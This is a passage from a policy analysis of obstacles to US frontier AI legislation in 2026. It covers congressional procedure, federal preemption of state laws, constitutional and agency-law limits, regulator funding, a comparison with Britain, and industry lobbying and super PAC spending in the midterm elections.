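The attack was less influential than these dates suggest. A long bill takes more than two days to write, and the FRONTIER Act developed from a draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released in June. Better evidence of the attack's influence came in the autumn, when Senator Josh Hawley held a hearing about it and announced a bill on AI agents the next day. The attack therefore probably produced one bill and drew more attention to several others. The evidence that Mythos changed minds is stronger, because a sponsor said it did.

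The proposals also got tougher. Bullock noted that the June draft didn't make clear what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate. The July bill let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model.

But none of these bills has become law. Dangerous capabilities made it easier to introduce federal legislation, but introducing a bill is far easier than passing one. California and New York enacted their laws in 2025, before Mythos and without a disaster. Those laws mostly require disclosure, and California's stricter bill had already failed. On this limited evidence, legislatures can pass modest laws early, while stricter ones need a scare even to get started. The scares coincided with an election campaign, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

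*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a similar pattern in environmental law. Advocates of regulation often lose the first round or two, but regulation catches up as the polluting activity grows, the harm becomes harder to deny, and engineers show that the controls are affordable. This happened with pollution from cars. According to the article, the pattern counts as success only if the environment can tolerate the delay and nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

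A law can become easier to pass while becoming less likely to work. A ban on publishing the parameters of dangerous models would be most popular just after somebody had used such a model in an attack, but by then thousands of people might have copies.

### The atomic law of 1946 and the drug law of 1938

Congress has regulated some dangerous technologies before there was an industry to object, as with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and others only after people died, as with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938.

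| | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| State of the industry | No civilian nuclear industry | Large and well established |
| Time to pass | Just under a year after Hiroshima | Five years, the last eight months of them after a mass poisoning |
| Main rule | Government owns the nuclear material and nearly all the plants | Companies must submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug |
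| Main gap or mistake | Kept private companies and allies out | Did not require proof that a drug works |
| When Congress fixed it | 1954 | 1962 |

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It transferred the nuclear program from the army to a five-member civilian commission and kept most nuclear research secret by default. Congress had regulated the nuclear power industry more than a decade before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened in 1957.

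Winter and Bullock suggest that detailed rules on nuclear weapons would have been foolish before anyone was developing them. Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 after everyone had seen what the bombs did, but before anyone had a business to protect. The government already owned the bomb project, so there were no investors to lobby against the bill, and the main fight was over whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge. It is too late to regulate AI before anyone has a business to protect, since the four largest American companies that build frontier models are together worth more than $8 trillion.

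The act was also too strict. It ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had helped build the bomb and tested its own in 1952. It also stopped private companies from owning reactors until Congress rewrote it eight years later. That was a long delay, but in this case it probably did little harm because commercial reactors weren't ready.

The drug law shows how waiting can work, and what harm can happen in the meantime. Reformers introduced a bill in 1933 to replace a weak law from 1906, and opponents blocked it for years. In autumn 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, sold a liquid medicine made with diethylene glycol, a poison. The company hadn't tested the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Officials could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which meant it should have contained alcohol.

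President Roosevelt signed the new law in June 1938. Congress could move quickly because most of the bill already existed, and it added the safety filing in response to the deaths. The filing requirement was also fairly mild, since a company could start selling after 60 days unless officials objected. This case is probably the best historical argument for drafting AI bills that have no chance of passing yet. After a disaster, Congress will tend to use whatever text is available, and it would be better if people had already argued about the details.

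Waiting was possible in 1937 partly because the government could limit the damage. Inspectors tracked down the medicine through shops, doctors and patients, and recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons Massengill made. Regulators could not do the same with an AI model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

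## Obstacles inside government

Congress could act quickly after the poisonings of 1937 because most of the drug bill already existed. Several AI bills exist now too, but each still needs the agreement of committees, both chambers and the president. Any that became law would then have to survive in court, and an agency would need enough staff to apply it.

### Committees, the Senate and the veto

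The House of Representatives assigns each bill to the committees that cover its subject, and a bill usually dies if a committee ignores it. The June draft of the Great American AI Act was 269 pages long and covered subjects from teacher training to catastrophic risk. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that as a single bill, the draft could have gone to as many as eight committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills.

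As an illustration, suppose each of eight committees has an 80% chance of approving its part, independently of the others. The chance that all eight approve is

0.8^8 ≈ 17%

Real committees are less of an obstacle than this, because the Speaker can set them deadlines. Still, splitting the draft let the easy parts go first. The House Science Committee approved its share of the bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing in November.

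The Speaker also largely controls what the whole House votes on. In September, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Johnson had just told NBC that AI legislation can't be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He had earlier refused to reconvene a bipartisan task force on AI, so Democrats set up their own panel in December 2025 (MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that when the June draft came out, the panel's co-chairs said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of them, Ted Lieu, had led the old task force with Obernolte. If the task force had still existed, the two might have settled some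 of their differences before the draft was public.

Johnson loses the speakership in January, but committees will still compete for jurisdiction. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to replace him, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer hasn't taken a position on the joint committee.

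How much a select panel would help depends on its powers, which the House would set in its rules. In 2007 the House created a select committee on global warming that could hold hearings but couldn't send bills to the floor, so climate bills still went through the existing committees. In 2002 it put a select committee in charge of the bill creating the Department of Homeland Security and passed that bill about a month after its introduction. The attacks of September 2001 explain much of that speed, but the House can quickly bring a bill that crosses many committees' jurisdictions to a vote if its leaders overrule the committee chairs.

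In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, because a minority can otherwise keep talking. The president can then veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Here is what the new Congress would need if every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
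| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The seat numbers come from Lau and colleagues and from The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees* (2026). Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but the president could still veto their bills.

It is unclear whether President Trump would use his veto. In March the White House opposed creating any new federal body to write AI rules (Lennett 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*), and all three main bills would create one. On 14 September Trump called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax", but fifteen days later he signed the safety accord with the companies. He might sign a bill that resembled the accord but added penalties, and such a bill would probably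 also win the support of four Republican senators.

Lawmakers can also attach a measure to a bill the president badly wants. Members of both parties are trying to add limits on chip exports to this year's defence bill, and both Johnson and Jeffries support this. A veto would then also delay military programmes. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him nine days later. This route suits a short measure with wide support better than a licensing system, because opponents of a controversial addition can threaten to block the whole bill.

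### States against Washington

State legislatures have fewer of these problems, which is largely why the American laws on frontier developers are state laws. The federal government can cancel these laws by preemption. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject at all, as it did for airline prices and routes.

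Trump has tried to get a similar result without a statute. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. The task force, which the department set up in January, can argue that a state law conflicts with existing federal rules, interferes with trade between states or is otherwise illegal (CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*). But the order cannot strike down state laws by itself, since the department still has to win in court (Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*).

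A lawsuit may put enough pressure on a state to weaken its AI law before any court rules. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026)). In May, before any ruling, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based mostly on giving people notice (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The lawsuit wasn't the only reason. The governor had had doubts about the law since signing it, and the legislature had already delayed it once.

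#### The White House and Utah's HB 286

Utah's case is clearer because the White House wrote down what it wanted. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, proposed a transparency law with the same thresholds as California's. It would also have required a child protection plan for popular chatbots. A state House committee approved it without dissent.

On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), Fiefia said the White House never explained what was wrong with the bill.

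The letter had no legal force, so whatever effect it had presumably came from Utah Republicans not wanting a fight with a Republican president. Their voters seem to have minded such a fight less. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though many things can affect a single primary. He plans to bring the bill back next year.

#### How preemption got weaker

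Congress has considered four versions of preemption in about a year and a half:

| Date | Proposal | What states could still do |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Enforce general laws, but almost nothing specific to AI |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Regulate how people use AI, but not how companies develop it, for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Most things except new duties on developers about risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
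| November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | Go beyond the federal rules |

The June draft would have cancelled state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Trahan's office said these included the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and two other Californian laws, one of them on disclosing training data (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Bullock thinks courts would have applied the draft to more laws than these. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, courts could strike down a state law requiring chatbots to be safe for children if companies could comply only by training their models differently.

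In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze. By 19 November, Trahan had moved to "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three main bills now overrides stricter state laws.

#### Should there be one national rule?

The industry's main argument for federal preemption is consistency. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, points to online safety rules that require companies to check users' ages while other rules restrict the personal information needed for those checks (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Small firms suffer most from such conflicts because they can't afford lawyers for every state. CCIA's chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131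 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that, under CCIA's own assumptions, almost all of the saving is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

This argument is weak so far when applied to frontier developers, because the three state laws on them are nearly identical and put few duties on small firms. It would get stronger if thirty states passed different versions.

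A better argument is that states can't do the job well. Bullock argues that the federal government has far more staff and experience for writing complicated technical rules than states do. Illinois's audit law doesn't explicitly give any agency the power to define a good audit. xAI complied with California's SB 53 by publishing a safety framework that Bullock calls "barebones", and California can't do much about it. A federal agency with power to set minimum standards could reject such a framework. There is also a democratic argument, because California's rules affect users in Texas who can't vote there.

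These are good reasons to pass a federal law, but they don't show why it should override stricter state laws. The main argument against preemption is that it would block future state laws. States have acted much faster than Congress, and the June draft would have stopped them from responding to whatever models do from 2027 through 2029. Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI." If Congress then failed to update its own law, which is likely because it struggles to pass anything, the 2026 rules would apply to much more capable models.

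Bullock suggests a compromise in which Congress would cancel only the state laws that it replaces with federal rules on the same subject. A federal floor, which states could exceed, is safer for the states, but courts would sometimes have to decide whether a state law is "more protective". For example, federal law might give companies 72 hours to report a broad range of incidents, while a state gives them 24 hours to report a narrower range.

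The floor also removes what Republicans and the industry wanted from the deal. Obernolte had accepted audits and safety rules in exchange for preemption, and he hasn't formally joined the revised bill. Trahan may therefore have improved the bill but made it harder to get 60 votes in the Senate. The draft SAFE AI Act doesn't preempt stronger state laws and has one Republican sponsor, so a bill can attract Republican support without that preemption, but one sponsor is still well short of four senators.

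Delay makes the trade harder still. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, argues that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", because states keep passing laws that somebody will defend (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026)). So a company that wants one national rule has its own reason to want Congress to act soon.

### What the courts allow

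Even if Congress passes a strong law, AI companies could challenge it, and a regulator would have to work within limits that courts have tightened in recent years.

#### Free speech

A prior restraint is an order that stops someone from speaking before a court has found the speech illegal. American courts nearly always reject prior restraints, so it matters whether an AI model counts as speech.

The nearest precedent on whether the First Amendment protects AI models is a 1990s case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, needed a government licence to publish an encryption program, and a district judge held that its source code was speech. The appeals court distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine, and the case ended without a binding precedent. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment likely protects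 the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, the trained parameters. This seems reasonable, because nobody can read a trillion numbers for their meaning, but no higher court has settled the question.

Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme would probably survive even if judges treated models as speech, provided it had the right procedure. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof, and get a prompt decision from a judge. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does badly on the last requirement, because the government could suspend a model for up to 45 days before a court reviewed the evidence. Adding a fast court review would protect the company and help the law survive a constitutional challenge.

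Secrecy rules for AI research would be harder to defend in court. To stop researchers from publishing a training method, the government would probably have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. This is a serious problem for proposals that would restrict research on better algorithms to keep a compute limit effective. A regulator would face less legal risk in limiting what a company trains and releases than in limiting what its scientists write.

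Disclosure rules have done better so far. A federal judge refused xAI's request to block California's law on disclosing training data. California was defending that decision in the Ninth Circuit in July, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

The First Amendment also limits what a regulator can do to its critics. In August, a judge ruled for Anthropic against the Pentagon, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it (Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*).

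#### Agency rules and fines

Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency can't make decisions of great economic or political importance unless Congress has clearly given it the power. In 2022 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal. An AI regulator that tried to halt a training run under a vague duty to promote safety would probably lose in court for the same reason.

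Congress therefore has to spell out the powers it wants the regulator to have. The June draft didn't clearly require companies to act on a bad audit result, and Bullock warns that courts have become sceptical of agencies that fill such gaps by writing their own rules.

A single rule can also easily take more than a year because of public comments and lawsuits. Mark and Scher consider this delay the largest obstacle to licensing AI, since a rule about one generation of models may take effect when companies are already selling the next. An agency can skip the comments for "good cause", but judges read that exception narrowly. It would be safer for Congress to write simple temporary limits into the statute and let the agency replace them later.

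Fines have also become harder to impose. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that people accused of fraud by the Securities and Exchange Commission have a right to a jury trial when the agency seeks civil penalties. An AI regulator that wanted to fine a company for lying about its safety tests would probably have to sue and persuade a jury, rather than bring the case before its own judge.

#### An AI regulator the president can fire

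Congress used to give some agencies independence by letting the president fire their leaders only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving such a reason. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent and held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the firing was lawful (Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*). The majority reasoned that the commission uses executive power when it writes rules, enforces them and decides cases, and that the Constitution gives that power to the president.

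The same day, the court voted 5–4 to make an exception for the Federal Reserve. It relied on a tradition, dating back to the first national banks, of keeping monetary policy out of politics. AI regulation has no similar tradition, so Congress probably can't create an AI regulator whose leaders the president can't fire at will.

The ruling would have little effect on the three main bills, because they already put the regulator inside the Commerce Department. It matters more for the alternative, an independent commission of experts like the one Congress created for nuclear power. Under the ruling, a president could fire commissioners for suspending a friendly company's model or for refusing to suspend a critical one's.

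The ruling has a democratic justification, because voters can remove a president, while commissioners with fixed terms answer to nobody directly. But a regulator who can be fired at any moment is badly placed to resist the danger seen in June, when the executive acted against one company for reasons it didn't publish.

Congress can still write duties that apply no matter who holds the job, such as deadlines, published reasons and quick access to a judge. It can also let state attorneys general, whom a president can't fire, enforce the law.

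Congress gave these agencies broad powers when it thought they would be independent. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that courts might now ask whether Congress may hand so much lawmaking to officials the president controls. If the court took up that question, a statute that left most of the details to an AI regulator would be at risk, even though most experts recommend flexible rules for AI.

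### Too few people and too little money

A regulator with good legal powers still needs people who can tell whether a company's tests are valid. CAISI, the US federal testing body, has always been small. In 2024 Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for the year. Britain gave what is now its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023. The European Commission planned in 2024 for about 140 staff at its AI Office, who also handle subjects other than frontier models.

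Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure averaged about $69 million a day in the first nine months of 2026. This is how long it would take the company to spend as much as each body:

| Public body | Money | Anthropic spends as much in |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's predecessor, 2024 | Up to $10 million for the year | 3.5 hours |
| EU AI Office, 140 staff at an assumed $250,000 each | $35 million a year | 12 hours |
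| CAISI under the June 2026 draft | $100 million a year | 35 hours |
| British institute, starting budget | About $125 million | 44 hours |

The public figures are from different years, so they show only the rough scale. The comparison also exaggerates the problem a little, because a tester doesn't need to train a frontier model to examine one. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, enough to do serious work on a few developers.

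Hiring is probably the tighter limit. The main federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, and a frontier developer can offer an experienced researcher several times that, plus shares. Some people will accept less to do public work, but they may leave after two years for a company they used to test. Paying a few dozen specialists more would cost very little compared with the federal budget.

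Money authorised by law may also never reach the agency. An authorisation, like the June draft's $100 million a year, only permits Congress to provide money. Congress then has to appropriate it in a separate bill, and the executive has to spend it, which can no longer be taken for granted. Zoe Lofgren, who is set to chair the House Science Committee, accuses agencies of withholding money that Congress told them to spend, and her committee plans to look into apparent cases at the National Science Foundation, among others (FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*). A president who disliked a new AI regulator might be able to stop it from working by leaving its posts empty, without vetoing the law that created it or firing its head.

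Fees from the largest developers would provide steadier funding, but the fees would need to cover testing, not just registration as under the July FRONTIER Act. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue would have raised about $33 million in the first nine months of 2026. If the agency could keep the fees without a yearly vote, Congress could not underfund it so easily, but Congress would also lose some control.

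### Why Britain hasn't passed a law either

If these obstacles explained everything, countries without them would have frontier AI laws by now. Britain lacks most of them:

| Obstacle | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Committees | Can bury a bill | Can amend a government bill but rarely stop it |
| Second chamber | Must agree, usually with 60 votes | Can delay most bills by about a year |
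| Veto | President | None in practice; no monarch has refused a bill since 1708 |
| Regional laws | States can legislate, and Washington can try to stop them | Parliament can override the devolved legislatures |
| Courts | Can strike down a statute | Can't strike down an act of Parliament |
| Money and staff | Short | Short, but less so |

Labour won more than 400 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024, yet it does not appear to have passed the frontier AI law it promised.

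Part of the explanation is a habit of waiting, which Ritchie and colleagues trace back to at least 2016. Successive governments asked existing regulators to deal with particular uses of AI, and a 2022 policy paper stated that Britain should regulate the use of AI "rather than the technology itself". Ministers also want AI companies to invest in Britain. According to press reports in early 2025, they had delayed the bill partly to stay close to the Trump administration.

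Britain's weak bargaining position probably matters as much. Britain has no direct influence over the American companies, and its market is smaller than the EU's. A developer that disliked a British licensing rule could release its models there late or not at all, and Britain would lose more than the developer. Congress doesn't have this problem, because the companies are American.

The British government can also block a law by doing nothing. It controls most of the Commons timetable, so a bill that ministers don't want rarely passes, and supporters of a frontier AI law have to persuade the cabinet. In the United States, California could legislate while Congress was deadlocked, and any member of Congress can introduce a rival bill and build support for it.

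Even when the cabinet is willing, passing a law can take years. British ministers proposed a regulator for online harms in April 2019. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, although the government had a majority for most of that time.

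## Obstacles created by the companies' wealth and leaders

British ministers put off a frontier AI law partly because they wanted AI companies to invest in Britain. American lawmakers have the same incentive to delay, and they also face lobbyists, election spending and a few executives who can phone the president.

### Why a few rich companies are hard to regulate

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat large ones in politics. When a costly rule fails, every company in the industry benefits, including those that did nothing to stop it. A company will therefore pay for a lobbying campaign by itself only if its own share of the benefit is worth the price. Suppose a rule would cost an industry *G*, split equally among *n* companies, and a campaign costing *c* lowers the chance of the rule passing by *d*. One company gains by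 paying for the whole campaign if

d × G / n > c

If *G* is $10 billion, *d* is 1% and *c* is $10 million, this is true when there are fewer than ten companies. With five, each would expect to save $20 million by spending $10 million. With 1,000, each would expect to save only $100,000 and would rather let another company pay. Voters have even less reason to act. If the same rule were worth $50 to each of 250 million adults, its total value would be $12.5 billion, more than it would cost the industry. But raising the chance of getting the rule by one percentage point would be worth only 50 cents to each of them.

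George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to get the regulation they want, because they can offer politicians money and votes while most voters never hear about the details. Regulators also depend on companies for knowledge, and in frontier AI this is probably a more likely route to regulatory capture than money and votes. When House Democrats set up their AI commission in December 2025, they planned to develop expertise "in partnership" with AI companies and others (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Lau and colleagues write that a new cross-party caucus in the House will draw partly on its members' industry contacts when it responds to AI accidents. Those contacts can help members learn quickly what happened, but the companies decide what to tell them.

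Companies can also influence a government without lobbying it. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom pointed out that governments need jobs and tax revenue, and that private companies decide where to invest. Officials therefore avoid rules that might drive investment away, even if no company has threatened to leave. Texas has given Elon Musk's companies more than $1.6 billion in tax incentives, according to *Elon Musk's record $474 million election bet backfires in Texas* (Scripps News, 2026).

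This pressure has limits. In 2025 Greg Abbott, then governor of Texas, wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, after voters had turned against data centres, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new ones (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*), but he still lost the November election.

### What a short list of companies makes easier

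A regulator with a few dozen good inspectors could know every frontier developer well, while bank and food inspectors can't know every company they oversee that well. A law can also describe the companies so narrowly that it burdens hardly anyone else. It should probably describe them rather than name them, because the US Constitution forbids Congress to punish a particular party by statute. But Congress can name a company for purposes other than punishment. In 2017 it banned federal agencies from using software made by the Russian company Kaspersky, and an appeals court upheld the ban.

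Olson's argument also assumes that the companies want the same thing. But OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic has supported state laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), so money from one part of the industry partly cancels out money from another.

David Sacks, while he was Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded that the company was committed to American leadership in AI and agreed with the administration on key areas of policy (Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* (2025)). The state laws that Anthropic supported put their heaviest duties on companies like Anthropic and spare start-ups, so they seem poorly suited to keeping out competitors.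 But a company that funds a campaign for its own regulation will presumably prefer rules it finds acceptable.

### Lobbying

Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Three years later it spent 42 times that amount. The table combines Transformer's figures for 2025 with figures for 2026 from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

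| Company | July to September 2025 | July to September 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $2.15 million | 13% |
| Anthropic | $1.01 million | $2.11 million | 109% |
| OpenAI | $920,000 | $1.53 million | 66% |

Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Apple spent $3.1 million in the same quarter of 2026, and Google regularly spends over $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

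These sums are small for frontier developers. Anthropic earned enough to cover its lobbying bill for the quarter in about 17 minutes, while a campaign group has to raise the same money from donors.

The companies lobby for government support as well as against regulation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the aim has been "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning an industrial policy that supports AI (PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026)). OpenAI's third-quarter filing, for example, covered safety oversight, copyright, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. The antitrust protection could improve safety by making it easier for competitors to warn each other about dangerous models.

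A rich company can also burden its critics with subpoenas, which cost it very little but can take up weeks of a small charity's time. In 2025 OpenAI sent sweeping subpoenas to nonprofit critics, including the San Francisco Foundation, in an unsuccessful search for links to Musk. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called this an attempt to "chill speech". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas, although a colleague, Joshua Achiam, said one of them "doesn't seem great" (Transformer).

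### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't donate to candidates. Leading the Future wants a single national framework with light regulation. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. Its affiliate Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

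NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results:

| Network | Spending | Candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races not yet called |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

Leading the Future's record looks better than it is, because many of its candidates had safe seats. If each of its 48 candidates already had an 85% chance of winning, about 41 would have won without its help. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two biggest AI networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Primaries are a sensible target, since few people vote in them and many candidates are unknown.

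Individual races are better evidence:

| Race | AI money | Result | Did the money decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York House primary | Over $8 million against Alex Bores, over $19 million for him | Bores lost by about 4 points | Unclear |
| Montana House primary | $877,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint won by 30 points | Probably not, since Trump had endorsed him and the margin was huge |
| North Carolina House primary | Over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won | Possibly |
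| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost | No |
| Florida governor | Over $2 million for Byron Donalds | Donalds won | Perhaps not, and he came out for state AI rules that the group's donors oppose |

#### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed by June. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives several reasons to doubt that his loss proves AI money works. The winner, Micah Lasher, had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, New York's former mayor. Together with Leading the Future's $8 million, that comes to about $18 million, close to what AI safety groups spent supporting Bores. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chances rose from 10% when Leading the Future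 entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. The group's opposition may have helped him by making him famous.

Lasher said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company. The campaign also cost Leading the Future a planned second donation of $25 million from Brockman, who dropped it because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly. Staff therefore still have some leverage over what their leaders do in politics.

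#### Wins, losses and threats

Foushee's primary is the race that AI money is most likely to have decided. NDTV Profit describes her win as narrow, but Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, write that she "sailed" to victory. If the race was close, the money that may have made the difference came from the side that wants stricter rules.

Al Olszewski, who lost the Montana primary, blamed the ads and told the Los Angeles Times, "I got crushed." But Flint lost in November despite more than $500,000 from Leading the Future's Republican arm. Graham also lost, in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

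A super PAC can influence legislators without changing any election result, as long as they believe it could. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and many people credit it with producing a Congress friendly to cryptocurrency. According to Transformer, the evidence that it swung elections is weak. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, thinks Leading the Future likewise wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*).

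That threat should be weaker now that Brown has won back a Senate seat, in November, after campaigning against data centres. However, the industry's supporters need only enough sympathetic senators to block a bill, which is much easier than passing one. Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

### What the voters wanted

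In an NBC exit poll in November, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Because the question combined AI with data centres, we can't tell how many of these voters were concerned about frontier models rather than electricity bills. Two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The economy and the cost of living still mattered more to most voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

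Voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The campaign group Data Center Resistance estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1 (Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026)). The group has an interest in a dramatic figure, but the result would be impressive even if the spending gap were much smaller.

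Olson's theory helps explain why money failed here. People who live beside a proposed data centre each have a lot at stake, because they expect noise, higher bills or a water shortage, and they already know each other. A catastrophe that might kill anyone, anywhere, doesn't give any particular group the same reason to organise.

The measures regulate data centres, though, not AI models. Many cap the power a site can use, typically at 25 megawatts, or pause construction for a fixed period such as 180 days. A 25-megawatt cap would rule out the largest sites, such as one Meta is planning in Texas that will eventually use 40 times as much power. But developers can build elsewhere, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. The measures could also benefit companies that already own data centres, which the National Law Review notes may be able to charge higher rents because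 they'll face less new competition.

In an August survey of 1,000 Americans, 65% opposed data centres in their communities, as did 52% of Republicans. When the researchers asked why, 28% mentioned the environment and only 13% mentioned a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Opponents were more likely to support Democrats for Congress, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics (The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026)). This correlation doesn't prove that data centres changed anyone's vote.

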